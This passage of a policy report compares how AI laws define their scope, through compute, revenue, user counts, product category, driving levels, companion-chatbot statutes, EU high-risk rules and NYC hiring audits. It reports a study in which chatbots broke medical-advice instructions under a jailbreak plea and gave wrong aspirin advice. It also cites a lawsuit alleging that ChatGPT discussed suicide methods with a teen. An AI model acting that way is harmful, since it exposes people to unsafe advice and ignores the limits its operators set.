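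A new company may also be dangerous before it is large. It could pay roughly $170 million for a final training run of 10^26 operations and still spend far less than $1 billion in total. The developers that reach an ability first usually spend much more. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, mostly on experiments and other work besides the final training of released models. A competitor that learns from the results can skip many of those experiments. A spending test is therefore better at catching the first developer to reach a dangerous ability than those that copy it.

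Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their trigger could miss dangerous developers behind the frontier, and say they have no "very good answer" for regulating them. If only a manageable number of firms had a dangerous ability, a separate entity-based law might cover them. If the ability spread further, governments might consider restricting who can possess powerful models, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They are more confident about strengthening critical infrastructure against attack. They also maintain that the largest developers would still need their own rules, because some risks would appear at those companies first.

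They are less worried that companies would split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit. American courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and an attempt would be easy to notice because so few firms work at the frontier.

### The bill for the five fastest-moving laboratories

On December 7, 2026, California State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would select companies in a different way. Attorney General Bonta is a sponsor. The bill is mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), it would limit the share of computing power that a company may use for this work. Companies would also have to wait before using a new model internally to train others, and publish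 monthly reports that independent evaluators would verify. The state's Office of Emergency Services would adjust the computing limit and the waiting period every three months.

Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) describes the office's powers as more conditional, with limits allowed only after a finding that AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems.

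Becker said the bill would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest, but the early accounts don't name them or explain how the state would measure speed. The choice of measure could change the list considerably. If speed means improvement on tests over the past year, a laboratory catching up from far behind could rank above the leader. If it means growth in computing power, a company that found a more efficient training method could drop off the list as its models became more capable.

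A ranking has one advantage over a fixed number, because the list stays at five however cheap computing becomes and the law would not gradually spread to dozens of ordinary developers. But the list would also stay at five if eight laboratories were dangerous. A laboratory could also enter the list because a competitor slowed down, so a developer would find it difficult to know before a training run whether the law will apply. Being able to know this in advance is one of California's own criteria for a good definition. The state would also need data from the sixth and seventh laboratories to check the ranking, so some reporting duty would have to reach beyond the five.

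The state's November recommendations instead call for baseline safety standards for all AI developers, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The two ideas could work together if the baseline were cheap to meet and only the limits on self-improvement depended on the ranking.

### Counting users in the European Union

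Under the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online services, the European Commission can designate an online platform or search engine as "very large" if it has an average of at least 45 million monthly active users in the EU. That is about a tenth of the EU's population, and the Commission must adjust the figure if the population changes by 5% or more. Online platforms and search engines publish their own user counts at least every six months, averaged over the previous six months.

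A person counts as an active user of a platform after viewing its content once in a month, even without an account or a purchase. For a search engine, the person has to enter a query and see the results. Companies should avoid counting someone twice for using both a phone and a laptop, and they may leave out bots. But the Act doesn't require them to track people for this purpose, so the counts are partly estimates.

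The method of counting users can decide whether a company is covered. Zalando, a German online fashion shop, had about 83 million monthly users. It sells both its own stock and other sellers' goods, but only the sales by other sellers make it a platform under the Act. Zalando used the share of sales from other sellers to estimate that about 31 million people counted as platform users. In September 2025 the EU's General Court rejected this approach. Zalando could not show which visitors had seen only its own products, so the Commission was entitled to count all 83 million.

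ChatGPT raises a similar problem. The Act's strictest duties apply to search engines and to platforms that spread users' content to the public. A private conversation with a chatbot doesn't fit either category well, but ChatGPT can also search the web, so OpenAI reports how many people use ChatGPT search. The number of monthly users in the EU rose from 11.2 million in the six months to October 2024 to 41.3 million in the six months to March 2025 and 120.4 million in the six months to September 2025. The last figure is more than two and a half times the threshold.

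The heavier duties apply to a service with more than 45 million users only once the Commission has designated it. In early 2026 the Commission was still assessing whether to designate ChatGPT. This is difficult partly because ChatGPT can search without the user asking it to, so it is unclear which parts of the chatbot count as the search engine. The duties start four months after designation and include a yearly assessment of risks to society and an independent audit. A service keeps its designation until it has spent a full year below 45 million users. SB 53's heavier duties end after one year of low revenue.

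Under the AI Act, the Commission can consider, alongside compute, whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Because this measure counts registrations, a company that signed up and never came back would count the same as one that runs its whole business on the model.

ChatGPT search grew more than tenfold in less than a year, which greatly increased the number of people a fault could affect. The growth is not evidence that the underlying model became more capable of causing harm. A user count also doesn't help with an unreleased model, which has no public users. One of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was unreleased.

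## Product category and declared purpose

Most product-safety law assigns duties by product category, not by compute or company size, and a product's category depends largely on what its maker says it is for. Suppose a company sells an app that guides people through breathing exercises. If the company advertises the app as a way to relax, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) will leave it alone. If the company advertises the same app as a treatment for an anxiety disorder, the app is a medical device, and the company may have to give the FDA evidence before selling it.

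Lawyers call the declared use the intended purpose or, in American medical law, the intended use. It is an incidental property, because a new advertisement doesn't change what the code can do. It is less incidental than revenue, though, because people act on claims about what a product is for. Someone who reads that an app treats anxiety may stop seeing a therapist. The EU AI Act uses intended purpose to decide which systems fall under its list of high-risk uses.

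Classifying a product by its declared purpose suits products that do one thing, such as thermometers. It suits language models less well, according to participants in a February 2026 workshop held by the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, and described in its *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*. A language model may do things that its maker never validated, and the maker's intent doesn't always determine the output. The category can also depend on who the user is. Participants saw a recommendation to walk 10,000 steps a day as lifestyle advice, but thought it could be medical advice for a patient taking obesity medication.

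### Medical devices in the United States

American law defines a device as a machine or similar article, including software, intended to diagnose, cure, treat or prevent disease, or to affect how the body works. Device makers must register with FDA, follow quality rules and report injuries. Most AI devices are in the moderate-risk class, so their makers generally must also show, before selling a product, that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. By June 2026 FDA had authorized about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most of them for radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

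In 2016 Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition. Wellness software is exempt if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. Clinical decision support, which helps doctors and nurses make decisions about patients, is exempt if it meets all four criteria explained in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

1. It does not analyze medical images or signals such as a heart tracing.
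2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as symptoms, laboratory results or published guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

Software that advises patients directly doesn't qualify for this exemption, because the third criterion requires the user to be a health care professional. The FDA regards such software as a device, although it has chosen not to enforce the rules against some low-risk kinds.

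FDA revised its guidance on both exemptions on January 6, 2026, without asking for public comment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls this unusual for changes of this size. Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, said the aim was to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation in AI. FDA reissued the decision-support guidance on January 29.

The main change to FDA's clinical decision support guidance concerns software that gives one recommendation instead of a list of options. FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the product meets the other criteria. Critics of the 2022 guidance, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that FDA was adding conditions that Congress never wrote, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical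 Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

| Subject | FDA does not intend to enforce the rules | FDA still regulates the software |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | Predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours |
| Infection | Recommends a specific antibiotic from symptoms and medical history | Also analyzes spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
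| Back pain | Recommends one course of care for chronic pain | Recommends care after an injury that may need immediate treatment |
| Radiology | Summarizes a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis | Analyzes the image itself |

Urgency is a fairly good proxy for danger, because a doctor with minutes to act is unlikely to check the software's reasoning. The type of input is a weaker proxy, because a program can give bad advice about antibiotics whether it works from a patient's symptoms or from spectroscopy. FDA has said only that it doesn't intend to enforce the rules for software in the middle column, not that this software is harmless or falls outside the definition of a device. A later commissioner could therefore reverse the policy without Congress.

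WHOOP sells a fitness wristband with a feature, Blood Pressure Insights, that gives users a daily estimate of their blood pressure. FDA considered whether the wellness exemption covered this feature. The company said it was for wellness, not diagnosis, but FDA disagreed in July 2025. FDA's *Warning Letter* (2025) explains that regulators can infer intended use from a product's design and the circumstances of its sale as well as from the maker's words. A blood pressure estimate is closely tied to diagnosing high or low blood pressure, and WHOOP showed it on a gauge colored green, yellow and orange. The company's disclaimers did not outweigh this evidence, since some customers were using the feature to monitor their hypertension. FDA added that a falsely low reading could lead someone to delay treatment.

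Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger (2025), in *Blood Pressure Rising*, called this an aggressive approach to a wellness product. Six months later FDA moved toward WHOOP's position. Under FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a company may estimate blood pressure with a noninvasive sensor if it intends the result solely for wellness. It may not refer to specific diseases, use diagnostic thresholds, claim medical-grade accuracy or prompt users to take clinical action, and it must validate any numbers that look like clinical readings. FDA closed the WHOOP case in June 2026, citing the new guidance and changes WHOOP had made to the feature and its labeling (*Closeout Letter*, 2026). FDA did not describe those changes, so outsiders can't tell how much WHOOP made the feature safer and how much FDA relaxed its policy.

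### Chatbots that give medical advice

Companies that make general chatbots usually state that their products are not for medical advice, and FDA has not treated the chatbots as medical devices. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested whether the chatbots' answers were consistent with not being medical devices. They told 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3 that each was a decision-support tool in a doctor's office, that FDA had not authorized it as a device, and that it therefore must not give a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction, especially in an emergency.

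The researchers then made three requests in each of five medical settings. They asked for advice on preventive care, then for help with an emergency (cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, stroke or opioid overdose). Finally, they tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to get around a model's instructions, in which the user pleaded that he was just an intern and didn't know what to do. They ran each sequence five times, giving 25 answers per model to each request. They repeated the experiment with a longer prompt that included 48 examples from the FDA's guidance. The table shows the share of final answers that met the criteria for a device.

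| Request | GPT-4, short prompt | GPT-4, long prompt | Llama-3, short prompt | Llama-3, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Intern's plea | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

GPT-4 broke its instructions every time it received a plain request for help in an emergency, and the 48 examples didn't improve either model's overall result. A company therefore could not have kept these models outside the device category through instructions alone. The 2026 guidance wouldn't change much, because the FDA still regards software for urgent decisions as a device.

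The percentages measure how often an answer matched a legal description, not how often it would have hurt a patient. Weissman and colleagues judged all the recommendations clinically appropriate. That is hard to reconcile with their table of selected answers, which includes answers from Llama-3 that recommend aspirin for anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose. Aspirin doesn't treat anaphylaxis or an overdose, and it can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding.

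The experiment also produced a clear false positive. For the opioid overdose, GPT-4 advised calling emergency services, starting CPR and giving naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses. Weissman and colleagues point out that advice to use CPR and naloxone meets the device criteria, even though both are well-established ways for bystanders to save a life. If FDA applied the criteria to every chatbot answer, it would be regulating ordinary first-aid advice.

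ChatGPT Health is a more worrying case. OpenAI launched it in January 2026 as a service that can draw on users' own health records, and said it was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment." *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), written by two students and published by the Petrie-Flom Center, argues that this disclaimer doesn't settle whether the service is a medical device. FDA may consider how customers actually use a product, and the paper treats the lack of safeguards against self-diagnosis as part of the service's design. FDA's reasoning about WHOOP supports this argument. However, a blood pressure estimate points to one or two conditions, while a chatbot answers questions about anything, so its design is weaker evidence of any single use.

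Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, tested how well ChatGPT Health judged urgency. They wrote 60 medical cases and varied details such as the patient's race and insurance to produce 960 conversations. Three physicians decided how urgent each case was. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that the tool rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), ChatGPT Health did well on textbook emergencies such as strokes, but in one asthma case it identified early signs of respiratory failure and still advised waiting.

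The 52% figure may not carry over to ordinary use. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) objects that the researchers made the tool pick one of four letters and barred it from asking questions. OpenAI told Pulse Today that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested 15 other chatbots on 112 psychiatric cases and found only 23 answers that underrated an emergency, although the chatbots expressed high confidence in all 23. Even a low error rate would matter with about 40 million daily users, a figure Mount Sinai attributes to OpenAI. If one in a thousand had an emergency and the tool underrated 5% of those, it would mislead 2,000 people a day. If ChatGPT Health is that dangerous, FDA's category leaves out a product it should cover.

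FDA's response so far is a discussion paper, published in August 2026, that suggests rating generative AI by how far the software directs or carries out an action and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Both criteria measure danger more directly than a maker's label does. But Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that FDA left open which generative AI functions are devices. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive afterward that FDA had not yet authorized any generative AI device. McGuireWoods, a law firm, reports that the company UpDoc announced FDA clearance for software that uses language models to talk to patients. The two accounts conflict, unless FDA doesn't count UpDoc's product as generative.

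British regulators took a similar position on general chatbots early on. MHRA's *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023) says that a general-purpose model is unlikely to be a device if its developer makes no medical claims. Participants in the 2026 workshop wanted a product's actual function to determine whether it counts as a device, and thought simple disclaimers insufficient. They also said that under the current approach, a company that accepts regulation has to restrict what its chatbot will discuss, and frustrated patients may then turn to a general chatbot without those limits. They recommended that unregulated models stop giving medical advice, which would reduce the misses but could also stop the models from giving the advice about CPR.

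### Driving automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides driving automation into levels from 0 to 5 in its standard J3016. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. At Level 3, the car does all the driving under certain conditions, and the driver must take over when prompted. At Level 4, it needs no human backup within those conditions. A system's level depends on what the manufacturer designed it to do, not on how well it performs, so a Level 2 system that never makes a mistake is still Level 2.

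California's rules for autonomous vehicles start at Level 3. Through 2025, a company that wanted to test such a car needed a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), trained test drivers and $5 million of insurance or an equivalent guarantee. It had to report any collision involving injury or property damage within 10 days and file a yearly account of the times a human had to take over. Selling the car to the public required another permit. A company with a Level 2 car had none of these duties.

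Uber was the first company to test which cars California counted as autonomous. In December 2016 it put self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco without a permit, arguing that they were not autonomous because a person had to monitor them constantly. A week later, the California DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars. The department gave more weight to Uber's open aim of building a car that needed no driver than to the prototype's current need for supervision.

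Tesla made much the same argument in late 2020, when its lawyers wrote to the DMV about a new feature of its Full Self-Driving software that could steer through city streets. They classed the feature as Level 2 and said they expected the final release to remain Level 2. Meanwhile, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, was telling the public that the cars would soon drive themselves. The DMV accepted the classification, so Tesla could have ordinary customers try out the software on public roads without trained test drivers or state crash reports. Tesla reported no autonomous test miles in California from 2020 through 2024.

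By February 2023 the software was in about 363,000 cars in the United States. Tesla recalled it that month because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, had found that it could roll through stop signs or go straight from a turn-only lane. California's trigger had not covered the software. In November 2023 a Tesla using it killed a pedestrian in Arizona, one of four crashes in poor visibility that led NHTSA to open an investigation the next year.

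The Level 2 label may even hide a danger, because a driver who has to supervise a car that almost never errs will find it hard to stay alert. In 2024, NHTSA closed an investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system, after identifying at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. The agency described a gap between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. A regulator can learn from the SAE level who is supposed to be watching the road, but not whether that person is watching it.

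The rules for Level 4 cars also produce false alarms. If another driver runs into the back of a Level 4 test car waiting at a red light, the company testing it has to send California a report. The Level 4 cars with the longest record seem to be safer than human drivers. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars with insurance claims against human drivers, and found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. But Waymo helped write that study, and its cars may be safe partly because of years of permits and reporting. The red-light report is therefore a better example of a false alarm than the permit is.

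In January 2022 the DMV told a state senator that it was reconsidering how it classified Tesla's software, but it acted mainly against Tesla's advertising. That July it accused the company of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". A state law in force since 2023 prohibits names that make partial automation sound autonomous. In December 2025 the department adopted a judge's finding against Tesla and threatened a 30-day suspension of its license to sell cars. Tesla had already added the word "Supervised" to Full Self-Driving. It stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and in February 2026 the DMV announced that it would not suspend the license. The DMV had made Tesla's advertising match the software's legal category, but had left the software outside the category that requires permits and crash reports.

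Federal regulators reduced this problem by collecting crash data on cars both below and above Level 3. Since June 2021, NHTSA has ordered companies to report crashes of Level 2 cars as well as more automated ones if the system was on within 30 seconds of the crash. Reports up to May 2022 covered 392 crashes of Level 2 cars, 273 of them Teslas, and 130 crashes of cars at higher levels. An order that started at Level 3, as California's rules do, would have left out the 392 Level 2 crashes. These figures don't show that Teslas crash more often, because NHTSA had no data on miles driven. Tesla's cars also send crash data to the company automatically, while other makers may never hear of a crash. The order still requires less for Level 2 cars, for which companies report only the more serious crashes, and NHTSA narrowed that duty further in 2025.

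### Companion chatbots

Chatbots that people use for comfort or friendship may act like therapists, and their makers may call them something else. Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues (2025) argue in *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* that medical regulation should apply to language models that behave like therapists. State legislatures have instead created a new category, the companion chatbot, which California's SB 243 and New York's law on AI companions define differently.

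| | California SB 243 | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In effect since | January 1, 2026 | November 5, 2025 |
| Main test | Gives human-like responses and is capable of meeting a user's social needs, including by keeping up a relationship over several conversations | Is designed to simulate a lasting human-like relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about feelings and discussing personal matters |
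| Exclusions | Bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity, internal research or technical help; game characters that keep to the game; simple voice assistants on speakers | Customer-service and internal business tools; systems primarily designed and marketed for efficiency, research or technical help |
| Main duties | Tell users it is an AI if they might be misled; follow a published protocol on suicide; remind known minors to take a break every three hours and keep sexual images from them | Tell users it is an AI at the start and every three hours; follow a protocol on suicide |

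New York's trigger depends on how a chatbot is designed and marketed, while California's depends mainly on what it can do, and its intended purpose matters only for the exclusions. This difference affects general assistants such as ChatGPT. In New York, OpenAI could argue that it designed and marketed ChatGPT primarily for research and getting work done. In California, it would have to show that people use ChatGPT only for such purposes, but people plainly use it for other things too.

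Companionship is a small part of what ChatGPT does, but ChatGPT is used so widely that an exclusion based on main purpose could leave out a very large number of conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by OpenAI researchers and outside economists, classified a sample of messages and found that 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection. Users were then sending 18 billion messages a week, so that is about 340 million messages. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

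Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 and later talked to it about suicide. He died in April 2025. His parents allege in a lawsuit that the chatbot discussed methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. Neither state's law was in effect at the time. If the allegations are true, a trigger that exempted ChatGPT as a homework and research tool would not cover the kind of harm legislators wrote these laws to prevent.

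California's broader test is more likely to cover products that don't warrant oversight. In a hypothetical app for practicing Spanish, a friendly café owner remembers the learner's name and asks about her weekend. The character gives human-like responses and keeps up a relationship, and language teaching is not among the exclusions, so the company would need a suicide protocol. This might not be a great burden, and a lonely learner might well confide in the café owner. Stricter duties would make the same breadth harder to justify. On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from minors unless the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms. He warned that such broad restrictions might amount to a total ban on minors using these products.

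The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, has so far avoided defining companion chatbots. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions. The seven included OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent company and Character.AI, which specializes in chatbot characters. From July 2027, California will require companies to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Only companies that accept that the law covers them will report, as with New York City's audits of hiring tools.

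### The case for categories

When a product belongs to a category that a regulator already oversees, the regulator knows what can go wrong with it. FDA had cleared other blood pressure monitors before it considered WHOOP's blood pressure feature. It knew why a falsely low reading is dangerous, and it could require the same evidence from WHOOP that it had required from the makers of those monitors. Two blood pressure monitors need much the same tests, but two models trained with 10^26 operations might need entirely different ones, so a compute figure doesn't give a regulator the same starting point.

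Declaring a purpose also commits a company to it. If a maker says that its software finds collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, regulators know which patients and error rates to examine, and a court can compare the product with the claim. Tesla had told the DMV in letters that its software needed constant supervision, which made it hard to defend the name "Full Self-Driving". Enforcement was slow, with more than three years between the DMV's accusation and its decision.

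This defense is strongest for a product with a narrow purpose and weakest for a general chatbot, whose maker promises little that is specific. In announcing its August discussion paper, FDA proposed one way to extend the defense, a "competency assessment" modeled loosely on how medicine trains and evaluates doctors. A company would first run its software through benchmark tests and then confirm the results in clinical use. Doctors, like chatbots, face an unlimited range of questions, and examiners have never tried to test them on every one. But FDA can require such an assessment only for software it already classes as a device.

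## Sector and type of decision

No agency like the FDA tests software for ranking job applicants before it is sold. Legislators who worry about such software usually attach duties to the field in which people use it, such as hiring, lending or education. Under many laws, the duties also depend on how much weight the software's output carries in a decision about a person.

The sector where a tool is used and the weight its output carries in a decision are both proxies for the risk of harm. The sector indicates what a person could lose, and the weight indicates how easily a tool's mistake could become an employer's or a bank's mistake. Neither shows whether a particular tool is biased or how often it makes mistakes. Both are still more closely tied to harm than compute or revenue is, since a bad score hurts an applicant only when somebody acts on it.

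### The EU's route to high-risk status

The EU AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, and a provider has to follow several steps to determine whether its system is high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the steps but are not binding.

The software must first be an AI system, meaning that it infers from its input how to produce an output. Software that only follows rules written by people doesn't qualify. If a bank's staff write a points system by hand and a program adds up the points, the Act doesn't cover the program, even if the scoring is unfair to some applicants.

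The provider then checks Annex I, a list of EU product-safety laws for goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess the product. Software for detecting tumors on scans is usually high-risk for this reason.

Hiring and lending software becomes high-risk through Annex III, which lists uses in eight fields.

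| Field | Examples of listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance, recognizing emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic and in water, gas and electricity supply |
| Education | Deciding admissions, grading, detecting cheating in tests |
| Employment | Filtering applications, deciding promotions and dismissals, monitoring workers |
| Essential services | Deciding on public benefits, assessing creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance |
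| Law enforcement | Judging the reliability of evidence |
| Migration and borders | Helping to examine asylum and visa applications |
| Courts and elections | Helping judges interpret the law, influencing how people vote |

The list is narrower than the names of its fields suggest. It includes the pricing of life and health insurance but not of car insurance. A program that helps a private landlord choose tenants is on the list only if it also assesses their creditworthiness. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses to it.

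Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. To qualify, the system must do one of four things:

1. Perform a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate applications.
2. Improve work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter.
3. Detect departures from earlier decisions, such as a teacher's unusual grades, without replacing the human assessment.
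4. Prepare for an assessment, for example by translating documents that an official will read.

A system that profiles people doesn't qualify for the exemption. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as health, reliability or performance at work. A program that translates job applications could be exempt, but one that predicts how well each applicant would do the job is always high-risk, even if a recruiter reads every application afterward.

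This exception stops providers from passing off a score as mere preparation for a human decision. It also causes false alarms. Suppose a warehouse uses software that learns which workers prefer packing to driving and assigns tasks accordingly. Allocating tasks by personal behavior is on the list, and inferring preferences is profiling, so the software is high-risk even if workers can swap tasks freely.

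Providers make this assessment themselves. A provider that considers a listed system exempt must document its reasons before sale and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the reasons.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

None of the high-risk duties has started yet. The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, and also changed which systems the duties cover.

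| Subject | Before | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Start of duties for Annex III uses | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Start of duties for Annex I products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Safety component | Performs a safety function, or would endanger people or property if it failed | Same, but a safety function must have the intended purpose of preventing or reducing risks |
| Systems exempt under Article 6(3) | Provider registers them | Provider still registers them, with less information |
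| Machinery | Most of the AI Act's high-risk rules apply directly | The Commission must write equivalent rules into machinery law by August 2, 2028 |

The new definition of a safety component gives more importance to the maker's declared purpose. Under the amendment, functions intended only for convenience, user assistance or better performance are not safety functions. But a component still qualifies if its failure would endanger someone. Software that shortens the wait for a lift has no safety function, yet it would be a safety component if a fault could start the lift with the doors open.

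The amendment also clarifies a rule that makes coverage depend on a system's launch date. If a company has lawfully sold one unit before the duties begin, it can keep selling identical units without meeting those duties until it significantly changes the design. A hiring program launched in November 2027 could avoid duties that would apply to an identical program launched in January 2028. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The rule spares companies the cost of certifying old products again, but age does not make a program safer, and the rule gives its maker a reason not to redesign it.

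### How many systems are high-risk

The Commission's 2021 forecast that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk soon looked low. The 2023 appliedAI study examined 106 AI systems from business functions such as human resources, accounting and marketing. It classified about 19 (18%) as high-risk and 45 as not high-risk, and left about 42 (40%) unclassified. The unclassified systems came mainly from critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and product safety.

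Neither figure is an estimate for the current law. The 2021 draft did not contain Article 6(3), which lawmakers added during negotiations, and the Digital Omnibus has since narrowed the notion of a safety component. The 106 systems were also not a random sample of AI in use.

Even an exact figure for the share of systems that are high-risk would reveal little about harm, because it would count every system equally. If 10 of 100 systems are high-risk, one of the 10 might screen five million job applicants a year while the other nine are trials with a hundred people each. The share is 10% whether the large system works well or badly. A carefully tested grading program and a poorly tested one are also both labeled high-risk, because the label reflects what students could lose.

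The unclassified 40% isn't a middle band of risk either, since a system that lawyers can't classify may be harmless or very harmful.

### New York City's test for hiring tools

Local Law 144 covers software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" their own judgment in hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must check a covered tool for racial and gender bias every year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The law doesn't forbid biased tools but relies on publicity and other discrimination laws to discourage them.

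The city's 2023 rule defines "substantially assist or replace" to mean that the tool's score is the only factor in the decision, carries more weight than any other single factor, or overrules a conclusion reached in another way, for example by a manager. Mufson, Moss and Lamm (2023), in *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*, read this as allowing employers to skip the audit in all other cases.

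The second condition can produce odd results. Suppose one employer gives the tool's score a weight of 20% and eight other factors 10% each. The score outweighs every other factor, so the law applies. Another employer gives the score 50% and an interview 50%. The score has far more influence there, but it doesn't outweigh the interview, so the law doesn't apply.

Stated weights can also understate a tool's influence. The second employer's interview officially counts for half of the total. But if interviewers give everyone a 7 or an 8 out of 10 while the tool's scores run from 1 to 10, the tool decides the order of any two applicants whose tool scores differ by more than a point.

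*Null Compliance* points out that two employers can use identical software and have different duties, depending entirely on how each describes its internal process. This isn't always a flaw, because a score that a manager barely looks at does less harm than one that determines who gets an interview. But neither applicants nor researchers can see how much weight an employer gives the score.

### What a missing audit means

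In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices under Local Law 144. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined applicant might. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with job openings in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. Most of the employers hire Cornell graduates, so the rates may differ for warehouse or restaurant jobs.

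No audit could be found for about 95% of employers, but a missing audit is lawful if the employer has no such tool or has correctly judged its tool to be outside the law. An employer is probably in violation if it doesn't know about the law, is waiting for an auditor, is withholding an audit or has posted it where nobody can find it. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, a situation the study calls "null compliance".

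The rate of compliance with the audit rule could be anywhere from 5% to 100%. It was 5% if all 267 employers with openings in the city used covered tools, and 100% if only the 14 with audits did. Some of the 14 may have published an audit only to be safe, and one employer posted its audit with a long statement that the law did not apply to its tool.

The researchers also wrote to the employers, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One of the other three had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City. The 23 may all have been right, but an outsider could not check without seeing how their managers use the software.

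Published audits are also an unreliable sample of the tools in use. Auditors divide the rate at which a tool selects people from each group by the rate for the group selected most often. In American employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market have ratios below 0.8, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Withholding an audit can cost up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but publishing a bad one could help an applicant win a much more expensive discrimination case.

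The State Comptroller's December 2025 audit shows that the city did little to resolve these doubts. Enforcement depended on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the responsible agency. According to DLA Piper, the agency's staff also had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The agency has since agreed to interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. If it does this with employers that have published nothing, it could learn which of them the law really doesn't cover. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has become more aggressive in general under its new commissioner, Sam Levine.

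The EU's registration duty partly avoids New York's problem. When a provider relies on Article 6(3), the database shows that the system exists and that the provider considers it exempt, so an authority knows where to look. A provider that believes its system isn't on the Annex III list registers nothing, and the missing entry is as hard to interpret as a New York employer's silence.

### The SCHUFA ruling on automated decisions

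The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, also has a test of how much a computer contributes to a decision. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions, for example where the person has explicitly consented, but these require safeguards such as a right to human review.

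SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. A bank refused a loan to someone with a poor score, who then asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but treated the weights as a trade secret. It argued that Article 22 did not apply to it, because it only supplied information and the bank made the decision.

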